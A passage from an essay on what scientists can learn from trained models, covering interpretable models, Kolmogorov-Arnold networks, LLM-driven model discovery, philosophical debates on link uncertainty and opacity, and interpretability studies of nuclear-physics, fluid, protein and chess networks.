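which is 0 if the person ignores the model and 1 if they adopt its prediction. Again, there was no significant difference between the visible two-input model and the closed eight-input one.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. The fourth experiment supports this, since a warning about the unusual number of bathrooms removed the disadvantage. The third experiment fits too, because people who estimated a price first had looked at the apartment before they saw any weights.

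The participants were not property experts, and all the experiments used one kind of model for one task, so a doctor with a familiar scoring system might do better. The researchers knew which apartments the model would get wrong because they could see its large weight on bathrooms. Transparency may therefore be more useful to people who study a model before anyone uses it than to people who consult it case by case.

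### Networks made of curves

Some scientific models combine the flexibility of a neural network with parts that people can read. Ziming Liu and colleagues introduced Kolmogorov-Arnold networks in 2024. Instead of a single weight, each connection has a curve whose shape the network learns, and the units only add. The name comes from two Soviet mathematicians, Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold. They proved in the 1950s that any continuous function of n variables on a bounded region can be written as

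f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ Φ_q(Σ φ_qp(x_p))

where the outer sum has 2n + 1 terms, the inner sum runs over the n variables, and every Φ and φ is a continuous function of one variable.

Newton's law of gravitation shows why this could be useful, because we can rewrite the force as

F = exp(ln G + ln m₁ + ln m₂ − 2 ln r)

A network could represent the law with three curves leading into one unit and one curve leading out. A physicist who plotted these curves and recognised three logarithms and an exponential could write down the equation. This is symbolic regression on one curve at a time, which is much easier than searching for the whole formula at once.

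The theorem does not guarantee that the curves will be recognisable, and some functions may require extremely jagged ones. Size is also a problem. A layer that connects 100 units to 100 others has 10,000 curves, and someone who can read each one may still not understand what they do together. These networks are therefore best suited to problems with few variables, where a short formula is likely to exist.

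### Models that AI systems write

Language models can also write scientific models directly, as equations or computer programs. In Anthropic's *Teaching AI to build scientific models* (November 2026), Jakob Macke, Daniel Gedon and Stefan Wahl describe how AI is starting to change the way scientists build and interpret models. Their group at the University of Tübingen had already developed the system ModelSMC, which Wahl, Schenk and colleagues (2026) present in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery*.

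ModelSMC keeps a population of programs, each of which simulates the phenomenon under study. It repeatedly discards programs that explain the data poorly and copies those that explain them well. A language model then rewrites some of the programs, using feedback on earlier versions. The aim is to estimate how probable each program m is, given the data x:

p(m | x) ∝ p(m) ∫ p(x | m, θ) p(θ) dθ

Here p(m) is the probability that the language model would write the program, and θ is the program's adjustable parameters. The integral averages over all plausible parameter values, so a program that fits well with only a few of them scores lower than one that fits just as well with most of them.

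Wahl and colleagues tested ModelSMC on a model of how the kidneys regulate potassium. They replaced the part that describes the hormone aldosterone with a constant and used ModelSMC to repair the model. The data came from four diets, with measurements at only five times for each. In every run, the most probable programs had an aldosterone mechanism much like the original. This is impressive with so few data, but the original model appeared in 2022, so the language model may have been trained on text about it. The original mechanism was also fitted to data instead of derived from biology, so recovering it does not show that it is correct.

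They also gave ModelSMC a standard model of how nerve cells fire, along with recordings from ten real cells. The system usually added a slow potassium current, which ranked first among the additions in nine of ten runs. Several combinations of this current with others explained the recordings about equally well. Here the Rashomon effect is useful because neuroscientists can use it to see which part of the answer the data support and which part needs another experiment.

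Revising one program at a time gave a slightly better median fit on all three main tests than keeping a population of programs, but it produces a single answer and gives no indication of the alternatives. Wahl and colleagues did not compare either version with opaque networks, so their results don't show how much accuracy, if any, scientists would give up by using these programs.

A related system, AgentODE, writes differential equations, which describe how quantities change over time. *LLM-Guided ODE Discovery and Parameter Inference from Small-Cohort Aggregate Data* (2026) explains that AgentODE needs only summary statistics for a group, whereas earlier methods for finding equations required data on each individual. It could therefore be useful in medicine, where privacy rules often prevent researchers from sharing patients' records.

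Scientists can inspect and change any line of such a program, which they can't usefully do with a network's weights. But ModelSMC's programs can run to hundreds of lines, and the nerve-cell experiment produced 1,445 versions. Wahl and colleagues had a language model read and sort these versions to find out which currents they contained.

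## From explaining the model to explaining the world

Even a faithful explanation of a network may teach us nothing true about the phenomenon the network predicts. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to understanding phenomena with neural networks is a missing connection between model and world, and that opacity matters much less.

### How segregation could happen and how it does

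Sullivan starts with a much simpler model. The economist Thomas Schelling asked whether neighbourhoods could become segregated through individual preferences alone, without institutional racism. He put two kinds of coins on a checkerboard. His only rule was to move a coin to the nearest empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours were of the other kind. The coins end up in separate clusters, even though a coin with eight neighbours stays put as long as three are of its own kind.

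Schelling's model shows that mild preferences could cause segregation. Philosophers call this a how-possibly explanation. A how-actually explanation would identify what caused segregation in real cities. Studying the checkerboard can't reveal that, so researchers had to investigate why real people move house. They did so only many years later, and found limited support for Schelling's idea. Sullivan calls a lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon "link uncertainty". If institutional racism had turned out to cause all real segregation, Schelling's model would have explained none of it, however well people understood the model.

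Sullivan adds that people can learn from a model without knowing all its details. Suppose a climate model has to calculate factorials, such as 7! = 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. The computer can keep a running product, or it can reduce 7! to 7 × 6!, then 6! to 6 × 5!, and so on, and a climate scientist doesn't need to know which method it uses. But people do need to know something about how a model works. Someone who knew only that Schelling's model turns mixed boards into segregated ones would learn nothing about segregation. Sullivan thinks people know more than that about neural networks, because they know the training procedure and can use methods such as saliency maps to check roughly what a network responds to.

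### Three equally opaque networks

Sullivan then compares three networks that are about equally opaque but differ in link uncertainty. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York trained one of them, Deep Patient, on the medical records of more than 700,000 people. They used records up to 2013 to predict which of 78 conditions doctors would diagnose in 76,214 test patients in 2014, and reported a 15% increase in accuracy. Deep Patient did well on schizophrenia, which doctors find hard to predict, but badly on uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy.

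The researchers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had a test reveals little about who is ill. If so, Deep Patient was partly basing its predictions on doctors' decisions to order tests. Those decisions can be a good sign of illness, but they don't cause it. Sullivan concludes that Deep Patient can suggest correlations for researchers to investigate, for instance in clinical trials, but cannot yet explain why a patient became ill.

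Link uncertainty is much lower for a network that classifies photographs of moles and that its developers reported to be better at this than dermatologists. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance indicates whether it is cancerous, so they can use the network to explain why they should biopsy a particular mole. (The developers trained it mainly on images of white skin, so it is unreliable for other patients.) This example supports Sullivan less than it seems to, because the network helps explain the doctor's decision rather than the cancer.

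At the other extreme, Wang and Kosinski trained a network on photographs from dating websites to distinguish gay people from straight people. Given five photographs of each person, it could tell which of two people was gay 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. They argued that this supported the theory that hormones before birth affect both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But they also noted that the network responded to grooming and to the conventions of dating photographs, which have nothing to do with those hormones. The network could have been just as accurate if the theory were false, so its accuracy is very weak evidence for it. Sullivan also points out that all the photographs showed white Americans who were open about their orientation, and that other research counts against the theory.

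### Whether opacity matters after all

The three cases are good evidence that link uncertainty limits understanding. But as the philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart point out, the cases cannot show that opacity doesn't limit it too. To show that, Sullivan would need to compare models that are equally well linked to the world but differ in opacity.

Räz and Beisbart also reject the comparison with factorials. Someone who doesn't know how a computer calculates 7! still knows what it should calculate, because a short definition gives the answer for every number. Nobody has such a definition for recognising handwritten digits. A grid of 28 × 28 black or white dots allows 2⁷⁸⁴ (about 10²³⁶) possible pictures, and people have labelled only tens of thousands. Saliency maps don't help much, because each one covers a single picture.

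In *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig (2025) write that Räz and Beisbart think the core problem is that researchers do not fully understand which features a network picks up on or how it combines them. The network may therefore be right for the wrong reasons, and if so, it cannot show why the phenomenon occurs.

Sullivan (2022), in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, discusses a case of this kind. Medical researchers built a network that accurately predicted which patients with pneumonia would die, and they also wanted to use it to plan treatment. It classified patients with asthma as low risk. Their risk was low, but only because of the care hospitals already gave them. Sullivan sees this as a problem with how the model represents the world, while Räz and Beisbart would see it as coming from not understanding the model. Both descriptions are reasonable, because researchers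 could not ask why asthma was associated with survival until they noticed how the network used asthma in its predictions.

Much of this dispute is about the word "understanding". Räz and Beisbart accept that opaque networks can suggest hypotheses and improve understanding in the broad sense, for example by revealing correlations. They deny that such networks can explain why something happens, and Sullivan does not claim that they can without further evidence. The factual disagreement is about how much researchers must know about a network before they can gather that evidence. Sullivan thinks external checks, such as comparing the network with other models, are usually enough, but accepts that knowing which features matter can help reduce link uncertainty, which brings the two sides quite close.

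### What a network has learned and how

Florian Boge distinguishes opacity about how a network learns and computes its outputs from opacity about what it has found in the data. Boge and Mosig use particle physics to show that researchers can discover what a network has learned without discovering how. Physicists had trained networks to separate signs of a particle from background events. Giving a network extra quantities calculated from the laws of physics hardly improved its performance, but performance collapsed when physicists removed the information about such quantities from the data. The networks had evidently been extracting this information, although neither experiment revealed which units were involved.

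Räz and Beisbart want to know how the model behaves in general. Boge and Mosig disagree with them on a factual point, replying that knowing which features the model uses can be enough to start explaining the world. Their example supports them, but the physicists in it already knew which quantities to add and remove. Boge is most concerned about discoveries for which nobody yet has the right concepts, since a network's weights do not supply any. If a network picked out a new kind of particle by a pattern nobody had described, physicists might detect the particle reliably without understanding what they had detected.

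### Models that only describe the data

In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2026) questions the comparison with Schelling's checkerboard. Schelling had a mechanism but no evidence that it operated in real cities. Developers of neural networks have evidence, because they fit the network to measurements, but they don't know what causal mechanisms produce the patterns it has learned. Jensen calls this mechanism uncertainty. On this view, networks are phenomenological models, which describe observations without explaining them.

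A standard example of a phenomenological model is the formula that Johannes Rydberg published in 1888 for the light that hydrogen gives off:

1/λ = R(1/n₁² − 1/n₂²)

Here λ is the wavelength, n₁ and n₂ are whole numbers with n₂ larger than n₁, and R is a constant fitted to measurements. With n₁ = 2 and n₂ = 3, the formula gives 656 nanometres, the red line in hydrogen's spectrum. The formula was extremely accurate, but nobody knew why whole numbers mattered until Niels Bohr proposed his model of the atom in 1913. Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, also compare trained models with phenomenological ones, and argue that people mostly build trained models without relying on theories of the subject.

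Jensen thinks Sullivan overstates how much such models explain, and Deep Patient is a good example. Sullivan says it shows how it is possible to predict many diseases from medical records, but this is a fact about prediction. Unlike Schelling's model, which offers a possible cause of segregation, Deep Patient offers no possible cause of schizophrenia.

Jensen's and Sullivan's diagnoses can lead to different research, although they would differ partly in vocabulary if we counted a missing mechanism as a kind of missing link. Schelling's model needed data from real cities, whereas more data of the same kind may do little to reveal the mechanism behind a network's predictions. McCormick (2026) argues in *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* that where machine learning works best, many incompatible mechanisms would produce essentially the same relationships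 in the data.

The history of scurvy, which Boge and Mosig recount, shows why not knowing a mechanism matters in practice. In the eighteenth century the naval surgeon James Lind demonstrated that lemons cured the disease, and the British navy later gave every sailor a daily ration. Yet the remedy kept failing unpredictably for more than a century. People had boiled the juice to preserve it, stored it in copper, or replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes, not knowing that each change made the remedy less effective. Research published in 1933 identified vitamin C as the active ingredient, which explained the failures and led to a cheap synthetic version.

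### When a network would provide an explanation

Beisbart (2025), in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, considers a scientist who trains an ordinary network and uses it to predict an event correctly. Drawing on several theories of explanation, Beisbart sets five conditions for saying that the scientist understands why the event happened:

- There is an explanation: an argument that leads to the event, includes something like a law, cause or mechanism, and leaves out irrelevant information.
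- The explanation is correct, at least in its central respects.
- The scientist accepts it.
- The scientist has good reason to accept it.
- The scientist can reason with it, for example by working out what would have happened under slightly different conditions.

We can turn any network's prediction into an argument: the inputs are true, the world behaves as the network's function f implies, and therefore the output is true. But the premise about f isn't a known law, and it doesn't name a cause or describe a mechanism. It might be possible to break it down into premises that do, but someone who has only trained and run the network cannot tell. Without a known explanation to accept or reason with, the scientist will find the other conditions hard to meet as well.

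Beisbart's example is a group of 32 networks that forecast the weather almost as well as a leading European model. That model is a computer simulation, and nobody can follow all of its calculations either, but its programmers based it on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, so they know that it contains laws. Beisbart concludes that the problem with most networks is that people lack a description of the calculation in terms of the weather rather than units and weights. Opacity in Humphreys' sense is not the problem, since people can explain things with simulations that are just as opaque. Lemos and colleagues found such a description for planetary orbits, but Beisbart calls their result "explanation in, explanation out" because they had built so much of Newton's mechanics into the network.

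Beisbart acknowledges that whether networks "provide understanding" depends on what that phrase means. Scientists can use a trained model to look for causes by running it many times. For instance, Knüsel and Baumberger trained a model (not a neural network) on temperature records and the factors that heat or cool the earth. It reproduced the observed warming when they included human influences but not when they left them out.

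Beisbart's disagreement with Sullivan is more factual. A network can track correlations in the world very accurately, and so have low link uncertainty in one sense, without containing any explanation of them. Someone has to examine the network to find out whether it contains one.

To identify a cause, comparisons like Knüsel and Baumberger's also require that no other cause changes along with the chosen input. A network might predict storms from barometer readings, and entering a lower reading would make it forecast a storm. But pushing down the needle of a real barometer would not cause a storm, because low air pressure causes both the low reading and the storm.

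### Drawing conclusions about the world from a network

Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, offer a method for learning about the world from a trained model. A researcher states a question mathematically, checks that a perfect model could answer it, finds a calculation to extract the answer, carries it out with the available data, and estimates the error.

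They illustrate the method with an imaginary researcher, Laura, who uses real data from Portuguese schools to study how grades in Portuguese relate to grades in maths. Both are marked from 0 to 20. Laura first fits a straight line:

predicted maths grade = 10.46 + 0.77(x − 12.55)

where x is the Portuguese grade and 12.55 is its average. Each number means something. A student with an average Portuguese grade should get about 10.46 in maths, and each extra point in Portuguese goes with another 0.77 points in maths. Laura then trains a neural network on everything the data contain about each student, including age and parents' education. This reduces the average squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but the individual weights no longer stand for anything about students.

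Freiesleben and colleagues therefore look at what the network as a whole represents. When training minimises squared error, the best possible model is m(X) = E[Y | X], the average maths grade Y among students with characteristics X. Laura wants the average maths grade among students with a particular Portuguese grade x, whatever their other characteristics. Probability theory relates the two:

E[Y | x] = E[m(X) | x]

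Laura can therefore average the network's predictions for the students with each Portuguese grade. The curve suggests that maths and Portuguese grades are strongly related only when the Portuguese grade is between 8 and 17. So few students fall outside this range that the curve could be badly wrong there. For a question this simple, Laura could have averaged the real maths grades instead, but averaging predictions also works for questions that involve many characteristics at once.

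The margin of error has to account for the limited number of students and for the gap between the network and the best possible model. To include both, Freiesleben and colleagues assume that repeating the training procedure on many datasets would produce the best model on average. Nobody can test this assumption. They also assume that the data are independent samples from a single population, so Laura's curve might not hold in another country.

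Correlated inputs can make the results misleading. Suppose that a student's Portuguese grade always equals their maths grade from the previous year. Network A predicts this year's maths grade by copying last year's, while network B copies the Portuguese grade. The two networks make identical predictions for every real student, but the apparent effect of one more point in Portuguese depends on how we measure it:

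| Method | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Change the Portuguese grade and nothing else | 0 | 1 |
| Compare real students whose Portuguese grades differ by one point | 1 | 1 |

Changing one grade alone produces combinations that never occur among real students. This is a good way to find out which input a network uses, and Freiesleben and colleagues accept it for checking models. But Laura cannot use it to learn about students, since two equally accurate networks give different answers. Her method compares real students, so it gives the same answer for both networks. Measures of a feature's overall importance differ in similar ways, and Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2025) prove results about how to interpret them and make recommendations for scientists.

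Even a correct answer to Laura's question describes only an association. It doesn't show whether extra Portuguese lessons would improve anyone's maths. To find that out, a school could give the lessons to a random half of its students and compare the two groups' maths results.

### What AlphaFold explains

AlphaFold 2 was trained on about 170,000 protein structures that scientists had already determined. Its designers could compare its predictions with measured structures, so link uncertainty is low for questions about a protein's shape. Biologists can then use the predicted shape to help explain other things, such as why a drug blocks an enzyme. The drug may fit into a pocket on the enzyme's surface. AlphaFold can supply the shape of the pocket, but chemistry and experiments have to establish that the drug binds there and that this stops the enzyme from working.

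Song (2026) argues that AlphaFold's predictions are reliable because of their place in a network of other scientific products and communities, and not merely because they match external objects. This helps explain why biologists trust predictions that nobody has checked individually. But a prediction can fit with other research and still be wrong, and measuring the protein could reveal the mistake.

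Boge and Mosig conclude that AlphaFold has increased people's understanding of protein folds but not of folding, because it does not provide a mechanism. Freiesleben and colleagues' method makes the difficulty clearer. Even a perfect model of the relation between a protein's amino acid sequence and its final structure would leave open which parts of the chain come together first, because different routes could lead to the same structure. The training data also come from proteins whose structures scientists could measure, so they contain few examples of chains that fail to fold. A neat predicted structure for a mutated protein is therefore weak evidence that the real chain would fold at all.

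Sullivan, Jensen and Beisbart could describe this situation differently without disagreeing about the facts. Sullivan could say that AlphaFold's link to the process of protein folding is uncertain, Jensen could say that the mechanism is unknown, and Beisbart could say that nobody has shown that the network contains an explanation. Whether knowing millions of structures counts as understanding proteins depends mostly on how we define "understanding".

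AlphaFold might have learned some of the physics of folding, if that helped it to predict structures, but researchers would have to look inside the network to find out. Boge and Mosig argue that explanations reached in this way should be testable, like any other scientific explanation. Suppose the network's internal activity suggested that two parts of the protein chain come together early and hold the rest in place. Biochemists could replace an amino acid in one of those parts and test whether the protein folds more slowly.

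## Scientific findings read out of trained networks

A trained network may contain knowledge that nobody has yet, but it counts as a scientific finding only after researchers have read it out of the network and checked it. To judge how far they have got, it helps to ask whether the finding was new, whether they tested it by intervening in the network, and whether anyone confirmed it in the world. Physicists could not have learned much that was new from the orbit networks, because researchers chose orbits for being well understood. There is more left to discover in nuclear physics, fluid dynamics and biology.

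### The helix in nuclear physics

An atom's nucleus consists of Z protons and N neutrons, and its binding energy is the energy it would take to pull them all apart. Since the 1930s physicists have estimated this energy with a formula that treats the nucleus as a drop of liquid:

E = a₁A − a₂A^(2/3) − a₃Z(Z − 1)/A^(1/3) − a₄(N − Z)²/A + δ

Here A = N + Z, and physicists fit the constants a₁ to a₄ to measurements. The term a₁A grows with the volume of the drop. The next two terms account for surface particles, which have fewer neighbours to hold them, and for the electrical repulsion between protons. The term with (N − Z)² lowers the energy when the numbers of protons and neutrons differ. The term δ raises the energy if both numbers are even and lowers it if both are odd.

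Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, trained small transformers on data for 3,363 nuclei. The networks received the proton number (Z) and neutron number (N) as arbitrary symbols, so nothing in the input showed that 50 comes after 49. During training, a network gives each symbol a position in a high-dimensional space. The numbers lay roughly in order along a helix when the researchers plotted these positions along the three directions of greatest variation.

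Kitouni and colleagues tested the helix's role by changing its shape and running the rest of the network on the altered positions. Stretching it added a roughly constant amount of energy per particle, as a larger a₁ would. For a fixed number of protons, the energy per particle rises and then falls as neutrons are added. Widening the helix made this arch sharper, much as a larger a₄ would. Doubling the number of turns doubled the number of arches, which corresponds to nothing in the formula. The tests they describe in most detail used a network trained on the formula's own output instead of measurements, so some agreement with the formula was to be expected. They conclude that they have fully described how the network predicts binding energies, but concede in an appendix that "the full picture is not completely clear yet".

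Kitouni and colleagues also compared the main patterns in the last hidden layer with the terms of known theories. One pattern rose steadily with Z and N, like the volume term, and another alternated between odd and even numbers, like δ. A third looked like a staircase, which the liquid-drop formula cannot produce. The staircase resembles a correction from the nuclear shell model, in which nuclei with certain "magic" numbers of protons or neutrons, such as 50 and 82, are unusually stable. The researchers matched patterns to terms with a similarity score and by eye, and some such matches will occur by chance. The staircase is the most convincing match because the magic numbers are so irregular.

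The helix, however, is partly a product of the training procedure, which penalised large weights. When Kitouni and colleagues trained a network without the penalty, it reached comparable accuracy but arranged the numbers along a continuous curve that wasn't a helix. A physicist who didn't already know the theory could easily have mistaken the helix for a fact about nuclei.

The network also led to something new. Kitouni and colleagues ran PySR, the formula-searching program, on the patterns in the last hidden layer, and two of the patterns were enough to give

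E = c₁(10⁻⁶Z² − 0.09)[A + 2.5 sin(0.25 − 0.13N + 0.2Z)] + c₂ × 0.97^N + c₃

where c₁ to c₃ are fitted constants. The typical error of this formula was about 4,600 keV (thousand electronvolts), compared with 8,000 keV for the liquid-drop formula on the same data. A uranium nucleus has a binding energy of about 1.8 million keV, so both are quite accurate. Searching for a formula directly in the data gave worse results, which suggests that the network had divided the problem into more manageable parts. But the sine has no obvious physical meaning, and Kitouni and colleagues acknowledge that their formula is harder to interpret than the old one. What they could interpret was already known, and what was new they could not interpret.

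### How a transformer predicts a spring

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, studied a much simpler system, the harmonic oscillator (anything that moves like a weight on a spring), and tested their explanation more thoroughly. They trained 25 transformers of different sizes on 5,000 simulated series of positions and velocities, then tried to work out which method the transformers used to predict the next step.

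Without friction, a weight with position x and velocity v will have the following position and velocity after a time Δt:

x′ = x cos(ωΔt) + (v/ω) sin(ωΔt)

v′ = v cos(ωΔt) − ωx sin(ωΔt)

where ω measures how fast the spring oscillates. The four numbers that multiply x and v form a 2 × 2 matrix, called the matrix exponential. A network could also use an approximation. The Taylor method adds up terms with higher and higher powers of Δt, and the multistep method combines several earlier observations. Each method requires the network to work out a different intermediate quantity along the way.

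Kantamneni and colleagues set four criteria, in order of strength, for saying that a network uses a method. A probe should be able to read the method's intermediate quantity from the network's activity. Networks that encode this quantity better should predict better. The quantity should account for nearly all the variation in some part of the activity. Changing it inside the network should change the predictions in the expected way.

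| Measure | Multistep | Taylor | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe score (R²) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation between encoding and accuracy | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Largest share of activity explained | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Share of networks that beat guessing after the intervention | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

The matrix exponential did best on every criterion, but someone who had tested only the multistep method with probes would have found fairly good evidence for it. The three quantities all depend on ω and Δt, so a network that encodes one of them will seem to encode the others. Kantamneni and colleagues checked this by generating artificial activity from the matrix exponential alone, and the other two methods scored about as well on it as they had on the real networks.

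The intervention replaced part of a network's activity with what it would be if it contained only the intermediate quantity. When that quantity was the matrix exponential, 18 of the 25 networks still predicted better than always guessing the average, which is a low bar. A more demanding test was to insert the matrix for a different Δt and see whether the network behaved as if more or less time had passed between observations. The matrix exponential was again the most successful.

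This is strong evidence that the networks use the matrix, but it doesn't show that they have calculated the spring's frequency. Three successive observations are normally enough to calculate the matrix's four numbers by algebra, without knowing that they come from sines and cosines. The result also may not extend far. When Kantamneni and colleagues added friction, the largest share of activity that the matrix exponential explained fell from 0.78 to 0.16. They used simulated data without noise, and the physics was centuries old, so there was no new claim about the world to confirm. Their contribution is the set of criteria, which other researchers could apply where the answer is unknown if they can think of the right candidate methods.

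### Unclear features in a model of fluids

Large scientific models are harder to interpret than these small ones. Walrus, from the research group Polymathic, predicts the behaviour of many kinds of fluids and other continuous materials. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald, in *Sparse Probes, Murky Physics*, applied a sparse autoencoder to one of its layers and got more than 20,000 features, far too many to inspect one by one. They used enstrophy to decide which to look at. Enstrophy measures how much a fluid is swirling, and in two dimensions it is usually written as

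½ ∫ w² dA

where w is the fluid's local rate of rotation and the integral covers the whole area.

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald tested Walrus on shear flow, where neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other at different speeds. Physicists understand this flow well, so it should have been an easy case. Some features played similar roles when the researchers changed the simulation's settings, but only intermittently, and the features did not correspond neatly to the parts physicists usually divide a flow into.

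Walrus may represent fluids in a way physicists have never considered. Or it may use a familiar representation that the autoencoder has split awkwardly, or much of which is in other layers. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald leave this open. Applying the same autoencoder method to a copy of Walrus with random weights would at least show which features depend on training.

Walrus also made systematic mistakes, predicting flows that were too spread out in some conditions and too concentrated in others. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald connected some of these mistakes to changes in which features were active. If an unfamiliar feature is active mainly when the prediction is wrong, it is more likely part of the error than a discovery about fluids. Switching the feature off and running the model again would help show whether it causes the mistake.

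### Features of proteins and DNA

Biologists have less complete theories than physicists, so a network trained on biological data is more likely to contain something they don't know. ESM2 is a language model for proteins, which learned to fill in missing amino acids in millions of natural sequences. Tsui, Talreja and colleagues (2026), in *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders*, built a readable substitute for a small version of it with six layers. Their tool, ProtoMech, resembles the substitute that Lindsey and colleagues used to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. It estimates the output of each layer's main calculation, ŷ, from the features z in that layer and all earlier ones:

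ŷₗ = W₁z₁ + W₂z₂ + … + Wₗzₗ + b

where l is the layer and there is a separate set of matrices W for each layer.

They then looked for small circuits within the substitute that could recognise which family a protein belongs to or, using 12 sets of laboratory measurements, predict how mutations affect a protein's function.

| Task | Original model | Whole substitute | Circuit | Features in circuit |
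|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein families (F1 score) | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 150 |
| Effects of mutations (rank correlation) | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 167 |

The circuits use less than 1% of the available features on average, which makes them small enough for a person to study. But they leave out a lot, since the search usually stopped once a circuit reached 70% of the original model's performance. Tsui and colleagues also kept the original model's attention, which moves information between positions in the protein, and replaced only the rest. When they derived attention from the substitute too, errors built up from layer to layer and performance fell substantially.

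Many of the features correspond to known biology. One responds to a sequence of three amino acids that helps kinases, a large family of enzymes, function. Others respond to the site where an enzyme binds the helper molecule NADP+. To interpret a feature, Tsui and colleagues looked at the ten proteins in a reference database that activated it most and checked whether they shared a known motif. This procedure makes known motifs much easier to find than unknown ones. AMIR Lab, the Georgia Tech group that developed ProtoMech, acknowledges that current biological knowledge limits which features people can interpret, and that some circuits may involve mechanisms nobody has described well.

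Tsui and colleagues also forced features in a circuit to high values and used the model's output to choose up to five mutations that should improve a protein. They tried this on seven proteins and compared it with three other methods, one of which picked mutations at random. ProtoMech's best design scored highest on five of the seven, including one tie to two decimal places. For GB1, a piece of a bacterial protein that binds to antibodies, its best design scored 3.24, compared with 3.18 for a simpler substitute that treats each layer separately and −1.25 for the best random design.

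These scores came from another neural network rather than a laboratory. Tsui and colleagues trained it on measurements of real mutants and stayed within five mutations of the natural protein to make its estimates more reliable. But the scoring network had the same architecture as the networks they used to find the circuits and learned from the same kind of data. If both made the same mistake about a mutation, a useless protein could get a high score. The interventions show that the circuits affect what the model predicts, but checking whether those predictions are right would require making the proteins.

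*LAMBDA*, a benchmark for detecting prophages, includes a more independent test of a feature in the DNA model Evo 2. Prophages, which biologists knew about long before Evo 2, are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's own. Evo 2's developers had reported that the feature, number 19,746, was associated with prophages, and *LAMBDA* evaluates it on a separate set of genomes. In some genomes the feature was active exactly where the prophages were. In others it was noisy, or active in places unrelated to prophages. Its average score was 0.636 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, compared with 0.680 for a neural-network classifier based on Evo 2. The feature therefore carries information about prophages, but "prophage detector" describes it only roughly.

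Findings about easily measured properties may be the best candidates for laboratory confirmation. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* describes an autoencoder with 10,240 features for a model that predicts the temperature at which nanobodies, small antibody fragments, lose their shape. If a feature suggested that a certain amino acid keeps a nanobody stable, biochemists could test this by replacing that amino acid and heating the altered nanobody.

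### Concepts from AlphaZero

Even if a network contains new knowledge, people may not be able to learn it. Krenn's worry about solutions in physics that no physicist can understand depends on this, and chess is a good domain for studying it. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could read many human concepts from the network, although it was not trained on human games.

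Strong play may also involve concepts that people lack. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network, a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They could read human concepts, such as control of the centre, from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from deeper layers with only 50% to 65%. The deeper layers might use unfamiliar concepts, or they might discard information no longer needed to choose a move.

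Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for such concepts. They took two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, and collected positions in which the two preferred different moves. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. For each position, Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it chose with worse ones it had considered, and looked for a direction v in the network's activity that separated them:

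minimise Σ|vᵢ| such that v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every step t

Here zₜ⁺ is the network's activity t moves into the chosen continuation, and zₜ⁻ is its activity at the same point in a worse one. Minimising the sum keeps most entries of v at zero, so the concept involves as few units as possible. An all-zero v would satisfy the condition as written, so in practice the two sides have to differ by some margin. The network's activity along the resulting direction is higher when play follows AlphaZero's plan. Schut and colleagues could then find other positions in which the same direction separated good continuations from bad ones, and use them as examples of the concept.

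Most of these directions were useless, so they applied two filters. One kept only concepts that could be taught to another network. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of a concept's example positions. They trained it on some of the examples and tested it on the rest, and for comparison trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The student learned much faster from examples of a good concept than from random positions, and 50 rounds of training on those examples could be equivalent to between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of ordinary training. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

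A concept also had to be new. Schut and colleagues ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's games through the network and found the main directions in the activity for each set of games. They then tried to rebuild the concept's vector v from the k most important directions in each set, and kept the concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave a smaller error for every k they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. About 17 of every 1,000 initial candidates passed both filters.

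The test for novelty is reasonable but indirect. It shows that a direction fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones, but a grandmaster may still know an idea that rarely comes up in human games. Schut and colleagues accept that the concepts often combine familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. In one puzzle, the obvious move is to bring a bishop to a good central square. AlphaZero first uses the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreats it to that same square. The advanced pawn leaves Black's king slightly weaker, which later allows White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. White is better after this sacrifice, but would be losing if the pawn had not moved. Strong players know every part of this plan, but few would give up a queen for such a long-term advantage.

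### What four grandmasters learned

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player studied three or four concepts, and no two players had the same ones. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then saw AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

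| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

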